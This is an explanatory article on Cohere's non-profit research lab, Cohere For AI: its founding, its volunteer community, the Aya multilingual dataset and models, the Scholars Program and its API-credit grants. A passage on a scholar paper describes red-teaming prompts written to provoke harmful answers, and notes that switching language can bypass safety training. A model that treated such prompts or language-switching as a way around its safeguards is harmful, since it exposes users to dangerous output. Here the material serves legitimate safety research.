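# The Founding of Cohere For AI, Cohere's Non-Profit Open-Science Lab

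## The founding: what the 2022 announcements and interviews say

Cohere For AI, renamed Cohere Labs in April 2025, is a non-profit research lab and community that the Canadian AI company Cohere launched on 14 June 2022. Its first head was Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher from Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups. The lab does fundamental research into how machine learning works in general, rather than for a particular product. It also set out to include people who would not normally get the chance to do such research, and in her 2022 interviews Hooker talked about this second aim at least as much as the first.

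Cohere itself is a business that sells large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Its customers build them into chatbots, search tools and similar software. Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst, who had all studied computer science at the University of Toronto, started the company in September 2019, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's short biography *Ivan Zhang*. Gomez had already co-written the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all such models. The University of Toronto's *Alumni AI language processing startup Cohere raises US$125 million* (2022) reported that round four months before the lab's launch and five months after Cohere had raised US$40 million. It has since grown a good deal. Cohere's *North 2* describes its main product in late 2026, a platform for running AI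 agents wherever a business keeps its data. Canada's government has said it will buy a stake in Cohere for as much as $1.6 billion, according to the University of Toronto's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*.

### FOR.ai and its papers

The "For AI" in the lab's name is older than Cohere. According to Cohere Labs, a group of friends, classmates and engineers started a research collaboration called FOR.ai in 2017 so that people early in their careers could work with experienced researchers. Gomez and Zhang were among the co-founders. Cohere Labs also counts FOR.ai among the first community-run groups to support independent researchers around the world. VentureBeat published nearly the same sentence on the day of the 2022 launch, so both versions probably come from the lab. The group's papers are better evidence of what it did.

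In an early student project on codebreaking, *Unsupervised Cipher Cracking Using Discrete GANs* (2018), Gomez, Huang and colleagues asked whether a neural network could learn to undo a cipher from unpaired samples of plain and enciphered text, without being given the key or letter frequencies. Two networks, called generators, convert the text, one in each direction. Two others, called discriminators, learn to tell converted text from real text, and the generators improve by learning to fool them. The system also penalizes the generators when text converted to the other form and back differs from the original.

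This method is difficult to apply to text because words are discrete. A real word enters the system as a list of zeros with a single 1, while a generator outputs a range of probabilities, so a discriminator can tell them apart by format alone without learning whether the decipherment is right. The students instead compared embeddings, the lists of continuous numbers that a network uses to represent words, and added a known technique for stabilizing the discriminators. They reported good performance in every training run, compared with about half of the runs with CycleGAN, the image-conversion method they had adapted. Their system also solved ciphers with vocabularies of more than 200 words, while earlier work had handled about 26 characters.

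Five Toronto undergraduates did this work. The University of Toronto's *Cracking the code* names two mentors, Roger Grosse of the university's computer science department and Łukasz Kaiser of Google Brain, who also co-wrote the paper. A non-profit called AI Grant gave the team nearly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The students hoped to recruit more members, though Zhang warned that the work was gruelling and that experiments took days to run.

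A later paper on making networks smaller, *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout* (Gomez, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), is closer to the concerns of the 2022 lab. Engineers often train a large network and then prune it, deleting the weights (its adjustable numbers) that seem to matter least. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a network for this, and accuracy can suffer. Targeted dropout prepares the network by ranking its N weights by size at each training step and switching off each weight in the smallest fraction γ with probability α, so that on average (1 − γα)N weights stay active. The network learns not to rely on weights that pruning will later delete, but because they are switched off at random, a small weight can still grow if it turns out to be useful.

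The team first tried this on a toy network with ten hidden units that classified small images. They set γ at 75% and α at 50%, so about 62% of the weights were active at any step. Pruning cut accuracy from 38.1% to 26.1% without the method, but with it accuracy stayed at 40.1%. On ResNet-32, a much larger image network, the team could delete 99% of the weights and lose less than four percentage points of accuracy. Four of the paper's seven contributors gave FOR.ai as an affiliation. The other three were Geoffrey Hinton and Kevin Swersky of Google Brain and Yarin Gal of Oxford.

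Both papers support the founding story's claim that students and other newcomers published alongside senior researchers. They offer less support for the claim about independent researchers around the world, since all five students on the cipher paper were at the same well-connected university. Cohere Labs writes that FOR.ai was "brought back" in June 2022, which implies that the group had lapsed at some point after this work.

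### Sara Hooker before 2022

Gomez and Frosst invited Hooker to lead the revived group, according to a 2025 profile in Fortune. She grew up in Mozambique, Eswatini, Kenya and Liberia, and won a full scholarship to Carleton in Minnesota at 19. She wanted to become an economist, ideally at the World Bank. She came across machine learning while working in the San Francisco Bay Area, where she joined the online-course company Udemy in 2015. By 2017 she was working at Google Brain with Hinton and Samy Bengio.

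Her research there started from a complaint about how researchers evaluate models. They usually measure accuracy on a held-back set of test examples, but a model can score well and still fail in ways that matter to the people who use it. Hooker worked on training models to meet other standards as well, which her biography at TWIML, a machine-learning podcast, lists as "interpretable, compact, fair and robust". People can inspect the workings of an interpretable model, and a compact one runs on modest hardware. Fairness concerns whether some groups of people bear more of a model's errors than others, and robustness concerns whether the model still works well when conditions change. The targeted dropout paper is also about compactness, so Hooker and FOR.ai had been working on related problems.

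The other half of her record concerns access. Hooker's biography and the lab's launch release call her the founder of Delta Analytics, a Bay Area non-profit that sends volunteer data scientists and engineers to help other non-profits around the world. VentureBeat says, more cautiously, that she "helped found" it. She also co-founded the Trustworthy ML Initiative, a forum and seminar series. In *Expanding access to cutting edge A.I. might be the key*, Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, credits her with helping to establish Google's research lab in Ghana, the company's first in Africa. Both halves of her record make her a natural choice for a lab with two aims, and her years of work on access before Cohere offered her the job give that aim some credibility.

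### The launch on 14 June 2022

In its launch release, Cohere For AI (2022) promised open-source, fundamental machine-learning research and a community where members could meet colleagues and start collaborations. Hooker said the lab "aims to reimagine how, where, and by whom research is done", which became its motto, and called it the lab she wished had existed when she entered the field. Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, said that the potential of machine learning depends on work across a diverse set of people, disciplines and places.

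Cohere Labs has since changed the motto slightly. It now talks about changing "where, how, and by whom breakthroughs happen", which is a larger promise because research doesn't always lead to breakthroughs.

The release gives little detail about what the lab would study beyond the word "fundamental". Hooker named two topics to VentureBeat: efficiency and the amount of computing power that machine learning needs. These fit the lab's other aim of widening participation, because methods that need less computing let more people do research. If a useful experiment requires a very large number of chips, only people at a few rich organisations can run it, even if anyone in the world can join the mailing list. Hooker also wanted researchers to pursue their own interests, and mentioned collaborations already under way with other institutions, including Cambridge.

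The lab planned a series of talks, community groups and, "down the road", close mentoring. Cohere would supply the money and other resources, with what VentureBeat called "a distinct separation" to protect the lab's independence. By the time Kahn interviewed Hooker a few months later, the lab had announced a paid eight-month research programme. Hooker described a community with a wide range of views, whose members chose their own problems. Some were interested in symbolic AI, which works by explicit logical rules and has little to do with the models that Cohere sells. The only condition was that members make the systems they built open source.

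The people who made these statements had strong reasons to present the lab well. The statements are good evidence of what Hooker and Cohere intended and what they were willing to promise in public, where others could later hold them to it. The lab had hardly any results in June 2022, so the statements are not evidence of what it achieved.

AI safety is not among the themes the release lists. It refers to "responsible research across machine learning" but does not explain what would make research responsible. One press release is limited evidence, particularly as fairness, robustness and interpretability, the subjects of Hooker's earlier work, overlap with what many people mean by safety. An announcement from the same week by Cohere and Mila, the Montreal research institute, mentions technology that is "safe and impartial". When Kahn raised the danger that others might use openly published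 models for fraud or misinformation, Hooker accepted that there was a risk to discuss and hoped the lab could host the discussion. She did not suggest that this risk might ever be a reason to hold a model back.

Her later remarks suggest a disagreement about how to discuss AI risk more than a lack of interest in it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 23-word statement on AI's risk to humanity, which many prominent researchers signed. Hooker declined, and The Logic's *Cohere for AI head urges 'a more serious discussion' on AI risk* quotes her explanation that anyone could recite the whole text during a panel. The community has had a volunteer strand on the subject since January 2024, when Alif Munim (2024) became its lead for AI safety and alignment.

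### The argument for wider access

Hooker told VentureBeat that people usually enter machine-learning research through a bachelor's degree, then a master's, then a doctorate, and that few parts of the world offer that route. By her account, talented people who live elsewhere, or who come to the field late from another career, seldom get far enough for a lab to consider them. Someone can agree that this is unfair and want to change it without having a view on whether the change would benefit science.

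Hooker told Kahn that recruiting from a wider range of places helps the lab make progress. She rejected the assumption that the lab is giving up some progress for the sake of representation: "It is completely the opposite." The research departments of the big technology companies, she argued, are full of people who used to work in academic AI labs. They trained in the same places and approach research in the same way, which leads to a kind of groupthink. People from outside that system are more likely to try something else, so a lab that recruits them should produce more new ideas.

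This is an empirical claim, and Hooker offered little support for it in 2022. Her first-hand experience of one such department is some evidence, but she cited no study and gave no example of a discovery that a scattered team had made and a concentrated one had missed. Her later interviews add similar illustrations. In 2024 she said in the Carnegie Council's *Responsible AI & the Ethical Trade-offs of Large Models, with Sara Hooker* that work at the frontier requires different ways of looking at existing components, and in 2025 she complained to Fortune that people in Silicon Valley go to the same dinner parties and listen to the same tastemakers.

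The effect may not be large. An engineer who learns the subject alone in Monrovia or Maputo will probably use the same papers and code libraries as a student in California, so living elsewhere won't necessarily make them think differently. Newcomers also need supervision, and supervising them across many time zones takes up senior researchers' time. Neither point refutes Hooker, but settling the question requires comparing what such teams produce with what conventional teams produce on similar resources.

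Kahn takes her side because, he writes, companies are short of people with AI skills and a handful of universities will never train enough of them. His argument is easier to defend than hers because it assumes only that ability is more widespread than opportunity, and does not depend on outsiders having unusual ideas.

FOR.ai's history supports only part of the argument. Undergraduates with good mentors and some donated computing produced respectable research there, so a doctorate is evidently not required. But they worked in Toronto with Google researchers on hand, so their success is almost no evidence of how talented people would do a continent away from their mentors.

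Kahn also doubted that the organisation would keep its original form. He pointed out that OpenAI had also begun as a non-profit with unusual ideas about how to run research. In 2016 it held a free, self-organising "unconference" in San Francisco, which it never repeated. By 2022 it was a company that capped its investors' profits and had a close partnership with Microsoft.

Hooker's own test for the lab was much more modest than her argument. When VentureBeat asked where she would like it to be in a year or two, she said she would be happy if a talented engineer in a place with no access to the field joined one of its educational programmes. "I feel like that's the metric of success," she said. Taken literally, this test would be met by a single admission. It also measures only access, so the lab could meet it without showing whether including people from more places speeds up research.

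## The open-science community: membership counts and the Aya project

The engineers Hooker had in mind, who were talented but had no other way into the field, would most likely reach the lab through its open-science community. In this free online group, people from outside Cohere learn about machine learning and do research together. Open science here means research that outsiders can join and whose papers, data, code or models are published.

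### Joining and taking part

The lab reviews applications every week, according to Cohere Labs' *Open Science Initiative*. Successful applicants get a link to the community's server on Discord, a chat platform. Cohere Labs Community's guide for new members, *This is where all the magic happens*, lists 17 programmes. Most cover a research subject, such as computer vision, reinforcement learning, or AI safety and alignment, which Munim began leading in 2024. There are also groups for Asia and Africa and one for beginners. Active members propose the programmes. If enough people are interested, the proposer becomes a "community lead" and gets help from the lab's staff.

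In Cohere Labs Community's *From Showing Up to Leading*, Ahmad Anis, a deep-learning engineer, describes how he worked his way up in the community. Around 2023 he followed a link in one of Hooker's tweets, expecting to leave within days. He found a few hundred people, including working researchers who would talk to him, and started going to study groups. He then applied to lead the group for Asia, though he had never led a community before, and filled its calendar by writing to researchers he didn't know. The group has since hosted more than 80 talks, with about 150,000 views on YouTube. While helping to teach a New York University deep-learning course to other members, he realised he needed more mathematics, so he started a group for that too.

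Anis also joined the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project that began at the MIT Media Lab. He co-led a team in Expedition Aya, a programme where members form teams and finish a small research project within weeks. In 2025 he was first author of a workshop paper at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, on how models that handle both images and text struggle to understand changes to an image.

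Irem Ergun got a job at Cohere through the community. She joined as a participant about four years ago, according to a post that Cohere published on 4 December 2026, and now works on reinforcement learning at the company. Her affiliation in a February 2024 paper was already Cohere rather than the volunteer community, so she made the move in less than two years.

Jebish Purbey, who had few research opportunities in Nepal, comes closest to the engineer Hooker described. He first helped build multilingual benchmarks. During Expedition Aya, he noticed the work of another member, Ram Kadiyala, and the two founded the group on AI agents. Cohere Labs lists three of their papers that AACL, a computational-linguistics conference, accepted in 2025. It also says that the 2024 project they consider their strongest technical work of that period still has no publisher.

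Cohere and the lab chose to feature these members on their own websites. The members' stories show that a newcomer can become an author or an employee, but not how often this happens.

The membership figures don't settle that either. In June 2026 Cohere Labs reported 4,500 members from 150 countries. Two months earlier its community page had called them "4,500+ researchers", which is probably too broad a term. These are the lab's own figures, and they may well include people who joined the Discord once and never came back. The free summer school that Anis helped start gives a rough idea of how many people take part after signing up. In 2025 it drew more than 2,000 registrations, and more than 1,300 people came to live sessions, which takes much less commitment than writing a paper.

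### How volunteers built the Aya dataset

The Aya project is better evidence because its software recorded how much each volunteer did. The project took about a year, and the lab published the results in two papers in February 2024.

A newly trained language model continues text but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good answers. Almost all the existing pairs were in English. The Aya project, named after the Twi word for a fern, aimed to collect pairs from fluent speakers of many other languages (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, *Aya Dataset*, 2024).

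Anyone fluent in a language could register on the project's website, even without knowing anything about AI. At first the site accepted only Discord accounts, which people in some countries rarely have. Registrations from several new countries jumped once the team added Google accounts. Nearly half of the users used a mobile browser. In total, 2,997 people in 119 countries registered (110 countries according to the second paper). India had the most, with 346, while Afghanistan and Kuwait had one each. Some volunteers became "Language Ambassadors" for their own languages, and experienced researchers mentored junior ones. Most discussion was on Discord so that people in different time zones could follow it, and anyone could attend the monthly meetings or watch a recording.

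A volunteer might write a question and answer about a local dish. Other speakers of the language could then correct or expand the pair, and other volunteers rated each edit from 1 (much worse than the original) to 5 (much better). The team loaded about a million machine-translated pairs into the system so that people had something to edit from the start, but it particularly wanted new material from each culture. Telugu speakers, for example, added as many Sathakams, a traditional form of poetry, as they could find.

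The rewards were points, places on a leaderboard and, for the most active, certificates and project clothing. Halfway through, the team introduced a score that took account of quality as well as quantity:

Score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

E is the number of pairs a volunteer has edited, and Q is the average rating other volunteers gave those edits. C is the number of new pairs the volunteer has written, and T₊/T is the share of reviewed new pairs that others approved. A rating of 3 means an edit made no noticeable difference, so a volunteer whose edits average 3 or less earns no points for editing. A volunteer with 100 edits averaging 4.5 and 50 new pairs with 80% approval would score 150 + 40 = 190.

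Contributions became longer and more numerous after this change. But length is a weak sign of quality, since its correlation with approval was only 0.27 and the guidelines for volunteers included an instruction to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs.

The finished dataset contains 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, 31 of them "low-resource", meaning little digital text exists for training models. Volunteers wrote about two thirds of the pairs from scratch and edited the rest. In reviews, they approved about 81% of the new pairs, compared with about 50% of those from xP3, an older multilingual collection. The difference is encouraging, although the reviewers were judging their own community's work. They also missed or tolerated some poor contributions. One person made 3,684 contributions in three languages with prompts that were not phrased as requests.

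A small minority of the volunteers did most of the work. The average volunteer contributed on five days, and many made only one or two contributions. In 12 of the languages, five people or fewer supplied every example, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single person did. A model trained on the Zulu examples therefore learns from one volunteer's interests and habits of speech. The number of pairs in a language also had little to do with how many people speak it. Malagasy has 14,597 pairs and Kurdish has 79. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers made a strong start but withdrew because of the civil war in Myanmar, and the Armenian ambassador also left because of a conflict.

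Along with the dataset, the lab published a much larger collection of 513 million examples in 114 languages, which the team made by translating existing datasets or fitting them into templates that fluent speakers wrote. It also released a set of test questions and the code for the website.

### From the dataset to a model

Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, explain how they used this material to train a model that follows instructions in 101 languages. They started from mT5, a 13-billion-parameter Google model, because it had already been trained on all of those languages. mT5 was old by then, and they acknowledged that newer models were more powerful.

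The volunteers' pairs made up only about 0.7% of the 25 million examples in the training budget. The team tried mixtures in which these pairs filled 10% to 25% of training, so the model saw each one roughly 12 to 31 times. The volunteers also wrote the templates behind another 18.9 million examples, so their influence extended beyond these pairs. Much of the remaining data came from machine translation. For 6.8 million examples, the original English answers came from Command, Cohere's commercial model. Cohere's terms forbid training other models on its output, but the company made an exception for this project.

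In the main human evaluation, paid annotators preferred Aya's answers 75% of the time over those of mT0x, a version of mT5 that the team had tuned on an extended edition of xP3. Both models started from mT5, so the improvement must come from the new tuning data and how the team selected and weighted it. This comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the volunteers' pairs.

A bigger limitation is that the project classes all seven languages in this test (English, French, Spanish, Arabic, Russian, Hindi and Serbian) as high-resource. The 75% figure is therefore not direct evidence about the languages that most needed help. For those, the evidence comes from automatic benchmarks, some of which covered far more languages. Across these benchmarks, Aya scored 13.1% higher than mT0x on tasks such as choosing the right ending for a story, and 11.7% higher on translation, summarisation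 and question answering. Üstün and colleagues also trained a version of Aya to resist harmful requests. Human experts judged that this reduced harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78% to 89%.

Paid staff played a larger part in the Aya model than in the dataset. Ten of the dataset paper's 33 authors listed Cohere (six) or its lab (four) as their affiliation, not counting members of the volunteer community, compared with eight of the model paper's 17. Training the model also required large clusters of TPUv4 chips, Google's AI processors, which volunteers could hardly have supplied.

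BigScience, an earlier project that began in 2021, had divided the work in much the same way. More than 1,000 contributors from 66 nations built a language model called BLOOM. The company Hugging Face coordinated them and the French government subsidised their use of a supercomputer, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025). The Aya model did better on most tasks than BLOOMZ, a descendant of BLOOM with 176 billion parameters.

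Aya is good evidence that a scattered community can produce research material that a conventional lab would struggle to gather. It doesn't support Hooker's broader 2022 claim that people from outside the usual institutions bring new ideas about machine learning, because most of the volunteers contributed their knowledge of a language and a culture. A single project with no comparison group also can't show whether the lab would have achieved more by spending the same money on translators.

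### Later models and the meaning of "open"

The lab has changed its approach more than once since the first Aya model. Aya 23 covered only 23 languages, with versions of 8 billion and 35 billion parameters. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) explains that the team had found that adding so many languages hurt performance, and chose to cover fewer languages in more depth. Tiny Aya, which the lab was presenting as a new release in June 2026, returned to broader coverage, with more than 70 languages and models small enough to run on a phone. They have 3.35 billion parameters each, according to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), and serve five world regions.

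Tiny Aya has not solved the problem the volunteers were working on. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared it with other models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that it strongly favours the languages with the most data and underperforms on those with little or a moderate amount. The result is less damning because some of the other models were more than twice its size, but it concerns the languages for which the project began.

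The licences have also changed. In 2022 Hooker made it a condition that members open-source the systems they build. The first Aya release met that condition, because the lab put both the model and the data under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. Some later Aya models are "open weights", meaning that anyone can download their trained weights, but their licences bar commercial use. Linåker and colleagues cite the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires open-source licences for a model's weights, its code, and either its training data or a detailed account of that data. Such licences cannot exclude businesses, so these later models are not open source by that definition and do not meet the condition Hooker set for volunteers.

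Linåker and colleagues also discuss "openwashing", the practice of marketing models with restrictive licences as open source. Cohere Labs has been more careful in its recent wording. It promises "open-weights models" on its community page and accurately calls the 101-language Aya model open source.

Madeline Smith of Cohere says in the company's December 2026 post that it releases models so that researchers can "study, adapt, evaluate, and build on them" and outsiders can scrutinise AI systems. A non-commercial licence allows most of this. The experiments in the study of language heads, for instance, used a compressed copy of the smaller Aya 23 model. The restriction also suits Cohere because it makes its money by selling language models.

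The non-commercial licence matters more to people who want to build something with the models. The Malagasy ambassador planned hackathons in 2024 to make voice-to-text apps from the Aya dataset for speakers who cannot read. The dataset's licence would let someone turn such an app into a business, but they would need permission to charge for it if it ran on a non-commercial Aya model.

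## The Scholars Program and the research grants: rules, numbers and papers

The lab's Scholars Program hires a small number of people to do research full-time for about eight months. Volunteers in the open-science community also do research, mostly around their jobs or studies. The lab also gives outside researchers grants to use Cohere's models for free.

### Getting in and getting a project

Cohere For AI announced the Scholars Program on 22 September 2022, three months after its own launch. The announcement, published in Datanami as *Cohere For AI Announces ML Scholars Program* (2022), offered full-time, paid research from January to August 2023. Applicants needed no particular degree and no experience working in research. The only criterion was that they had not already published a machine-learning paper. Research labs usually want applicants who have published, so the rule kept the places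 for people those labs would probably turn away.

Scholars work remotely and don't have to relocate. Stöffelbauer (2025) explains in *Cohere Labs Scholars Program 2026* that the lab asked applicants for the 2026 cohort for a personal statement of under 500 words and a five-minute video on how to extend one of Cohere's recent research papers. Stöffelbauer had worked as a data scientist at Microsoft and taught machine learning part-time at the London School of Economics, but didn't get past the first round.

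Accounts differ on who chooses the research. Kahn reported in 2022 that the lab would select people for the strength of their ideas and the projects they wanted to pursue. But under the plan announced a week earlier, mentors would propose the projects and the lab would match scholars to them. Cohere Labs now tells applicants that they don't need to propose a project and that it will match them to one based on their skills, interests and background. Kahn may have been describing how the lab would judge applicants rather than what they would work on. The video fits that reading because it tests whether someone can come up with research ideas, though only ideas that build on Cohere's work.

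Hooker argues that outsiders bring new ideas, but if experienced researchers set the questions, a newcomer's different way of thinking can only affect the answers. The lab displays eight of the scholars' papers on the programme's page. All are about language models, and five are about multilingual models, the lab's speciality. None is about an alternative such as symbolic AI.

Still, choosing a good question is one of the hardest parts of research, and eight months is a short time. A beginner who starts with a well-chosen project is much more likely to finish a paper.

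In *Research 101*, maxisawesome, a scholar from the first cohort, compares the programme to an accelerated first year of a doctorate with less worry about what to study. The lab had set the problem of data pruning, removing part of a language model's training data without making the model worse. The scholar spent about a week too long searching the literature for a measure that would solve the problem at once, until someone said "Just start coding!" The scholar also learned to change one thing at a time and to try ideas first on a model that trains in two hours rather than 29. Writing the paper, the scholar's first to be published, took far longer than expected because several co-authors had different opinions about the text. The scholar wrote the post mostly as a personal reminder, and so had less reason to flatter the lab than the writers of stories Cohere commissions for its own site.

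### How the rules and the aim changed

The ban on earlier publications didn't last. Hooker (2023) did not mention it in *Cohere For AI Scholars Program*, which invited members of the Women in Machine Learning mailing list to apply for the second cohort. In *Research Scholar*, the job advertisement for the 2026 cohort, Cohere explicitly accepted people who had published, to help "aspiring researchers who face great obstacles". By June 2026 the programme's page expressed only a preference for strong engineers with "limited experience or no experience with published papers".

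The lab had good reason to relax the rule, which could exclude people it wanted to help. Its open-science community helped people publish, but under the rule, publishing could make them ineligible for the Scholars Program. Any one of Jebish Purbey's three conference papers from that community would have disqualified him.

The disadvantage is that a doctoral student with several papers and a well-known supervisor can now compete for the same places as a self-taught engineer. The student is the safer choice for a mentor who wants a finished paper by August. The old rule gave the lab's selectors no discretion, but they now decide how often to choose the engineer instead.

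The lab has also changed how it describes the programme's purpose. In 2022 it promised "an alternative point of entry" into research on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. In June 2026 its page listed "state-of-the-art research on frontier AI" first, then "a door to a top-tier industry research lab" for people at the start of their careers. The newer version is closer to a recruitment scheme. It may still serve the original idea, since sending the big companies people with different training is one way to reduce the groupthink that Hooker complained about. However, a scholar who goes home to start a research group in a country that has none would count as a success by the 2022 description but hardly by the newer one.

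### What the numbers leave out

Cohere Labs says its Scholars Program has had three cohorts, with scholars from 18 countries, more than 25 mentors and 14 published papers. The third ran from January to July 2025, according to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, and Cohere advertised a fourth for 12 January to 29 August 2026. The lab still listed three cohorts in June 2026, so its other figures are probably out of date too.

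The lab doesn't give the number of scholars. There must be at least about 18, unless some count towards more than one country, so the three cohorts had probably produced less than one paper per person when the lab compiled the figures. That is reasonable, because several scholars can share a paper and journals and conferences take months to review one, but it does mean that scholars aren't guaranteed a publication.

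The lab also does not explain what it means by a scholar's country. An engineer living in Nairobi and a Kenyan master's student living in Toronto could each add Kenya to the list, but only the engineer fits the description Hooker gave in 2022.

The lab does not appear to have published how many people applied to the programme, where they were from, or what became of those who got in. Without this information, it is hard to judge the programme's effect on access. The closest available source is a draft page on Cohere's site, Cohere Labs' *Charting new paths into ML research*, which advertises an "industry competitive salary" and shows the logos of five places where scholars have gone: Cohere, Cohere Labs, Mosaic Research, Stanford AI and Nvidia. The logos have no numbers beside them, so each could represent a single person, and two of the five belong to the programme's own hosts.

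Even a full list of the scholars' later jobs would not show whether the program got them into research, because anyone good enough to win a place might have found another way in a year later. A fairer test would compare the scholars with applicants who narrowly missed out, but only the lab has the records to do this.

It isn't clear whether there will be another cohort. On 10 November 2026 the menu on Cohere Labs' *Research Newsletter* page still included "Research Scholars". By 4 December, when Cohere published its post about the lab's community, the menu listed only the community and the grants. Neither Cohere nor the lab appears to have announced an end to the programme, and the menu may have changed for unrelated reasons.

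### A scholar paper on safety in several languages

One of the 14 papers, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), shows how much a newcomer can do with the lab's resources. It addresses the problem that developers train models to avoid harmful answers mostly in English, so speakers of other languages get less protection, and anyone can try to get around the safeguards by switching language. Some harms are also hard to recognise without knowing the place they come from.

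The team paid native speakers of eight languages to write red-teaming prompts, which are requests meant to provoke a harmful answer. The writers produced 7,419 prompts and labelled each one "global" if people everywhere would recognise the harm or "local" if it depends on a particular culture or history. A question about how many detergent capsules would kill someone is global. A request in Filipino for reasons why the Badjao should not go to school is local, because to recognise the harm a reader has to know that the Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out. About a third of the prompts were local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

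There were too few of these prompts to train on, so the team took 100 from each language and had Command R+, one of Cohere's commercial models, write variations. Two models answered each variation, and OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the better answer. This produced 5,457 safety examples, which the team mixed with 30,000 general ones so that about 15% of the training data concerned safety. Cohere again waived its ban on using its models' output to train other models.

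The team then compared two ways of training an 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23. In supervised fine-tuning, the model simply learns to reproduce the preferred answers. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, also uses the rejected ones, and trains the model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

Loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one. π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before DPO began. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model has to stay to its starting point. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls from about 0.69 to 0.22.

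Fine-tuning alone reduced harmful answers by 56.6% across six languages, and fine-tuning followed by DPO reduced them by 54.7%. Aakanksha and colleagues favoured the combination because it gave the best balance between safety and general quality. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model's answers to ordinary requests beat the original model's 71% of the time. The other 85% of the training examples were there to improve ordinary answers, so this isn't evidence that safety training made the model more useful. It does show that a developer can make safety data 15% of the training examples without sacrificing general quality.

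Training on local examples alone reduced global harms by 77.8%, beating training on global examples alone by 11.6%. Training on global examples also reduced local harms, but by less. A company that pays for local examples may therefore also get protection against global harms.

The 54.7% figure comes from a test in which the team translated the English prompts into the other languages, so that the requests were the same in every language. This allows a fair comparison between languages, but it doesn't measure whether the model recognises what Hindi or Arabic speakers in particular find harmful. The team tested that separately, using the original prompts. They left Filipino and Serbian out of all the experiments because Aya 23 did not cover them, although Filipino had the largest share of local harms.

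The team also used GPT-4 both to choose the preferred answers for training and, later, to judge which of the trained model's answers were harmful, so the model may have learned to match GPT-4's preferences as well as to behave more safely. The team checked GPT-4's judgements against human ones, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

The models in the study are now old, but the neglect it described has continued. Three of the paper's contributors helped to lead a survey of safety research on language models, which Cohere Labs (2025) reported on in its July 2025 newsletter. They found that English still dominated by a huge margin and that the gap between it and other languages was growing. Even widely used languages, such as those in the 2024 experiments, received very little attention.

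### Grants of credit

Researchers who want to study such problems without joining the lab can apply for one of its grants. The grants are API credits, a prepaid balance for using Cohere's models over the internet. Grantees send requests from their own software, and Cohere deducts the cost from the balance. They can't use the credits to pay salaries, buy computers or use another company's models. The credits cost Cohere less than their face value because it is giving away its own service.

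The grants began during the lab's first two years. Plushcap's *Announcing the Cohere For AI Research Grant Program* summarises the original offer, which was open to academic partners and favoured beneficial uses and safer technology. By mid-2024 the lab had supported more than 75 researchers in 18 countries, according to Plushcap's summary of its two-year review. opencode4good's *Cohere Labs Catalyst (API Credits) Grants Program*, a notice for scientific-software projects, gives later, second-hand figures of more than 250 grants and $350,000 in credits. That would be about $1,400 each, which could matter a lot to a student who wants to run a few thousand tests but is far less than eight months of a scholar's salary.

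The lab now calls its research grants Catalyst Grants and has widened the offer. According to Cohere Labs' *Build real-world impact with AI*, civic institutions and public-interest organisations can apply as well as academics, at any time of year, for projects that serve the public benefit or open science. The lab lists research subjects including safety, performance in languages other than English, and how well a model's behaviour matches people's values, but education, healthcare, climate change and sustainability now come first. It also asks applicants to think about practical results.

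The projects have changed in a similar way. Plushcap lists three from 2024. Jussi Jauhiainen and Agustín Garagorry at the University of Turku in Finland were building tools that adapt teaching materials to individual pupils. Luciana Benotti and Guido Ivetta at the National University of Córdoba were working with communities to detect stereotypes about Argentina in language models. Hannah Rose Kirk at Oxford was collecting feedback from diverse people for PRISM, a project separate from the lab's own paper of nearly the same name. In December 2026, Cohere singled out one recipient, Lemy, a non-profit tool in Toronto that helps frontline workers find housing, food and employment services for people who need them. Lemy runs on Cohere's models but isn't a research project in the usual sense.

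### Who sees safety findings first

Most grantees can publish their findings without showing them to anyone at Cohere. Those working on AI safety or responsible AI must send Cohere Labs their papers, datasets and other outputs at least four weeks before publication. The lab also expects them to report any vulnerability "unconditionally and immediately" to a safety address at Cohere.

The case for the first condition is strong. If a grantee publishes a prompt that reliably makes a Cohere model give dangerous instructions, anyone can copy it, and the people at risk include the customers of every business that has built the model into a product. For the same reason, security researchers commonly give a software company time to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. If anything, four weeks is short, because fixing a language model can mean retraining it and then checking that nothing else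 has broken.

The second condition is harder to justify in full, because it covers every safety output, including those that describe no vulnerability. If the Córdoba team found that Cohere's models repeated more stereotypes about Argentina than a competitor's, nobody could use that result in an attack, but Cohere would still have a month to prepare its reply. A grantee who runs out of credits also has to ask the lab for more, and might soften a conclusion without being asked to.

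The lab's wording also makes it unclear how much power it has over papers. It writes that it generally requires no "approval process" except in safety cases, which implies that those cases do need approval. But the steps it describes require only notice, and none of them lets Cohere block or change a paper. The lab does not commit to fixing a flaw by a certain date or to leaving a paper's conclusions alone.

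The four-week delay is a minor inconvenience for most academic papers, since peer review takes longer. The lab could ask for advance copies only when a paper describes a flaw that Cohere hasn't yet fixed, and state plainly that it has no veto, while keeping nearly all of the benefit. Until it makes these changes, researchers whose main purpose is to criticise Cohere's models would be wise to pay for their own access.

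## Non-profit status and independence: registers, later changes and a test case

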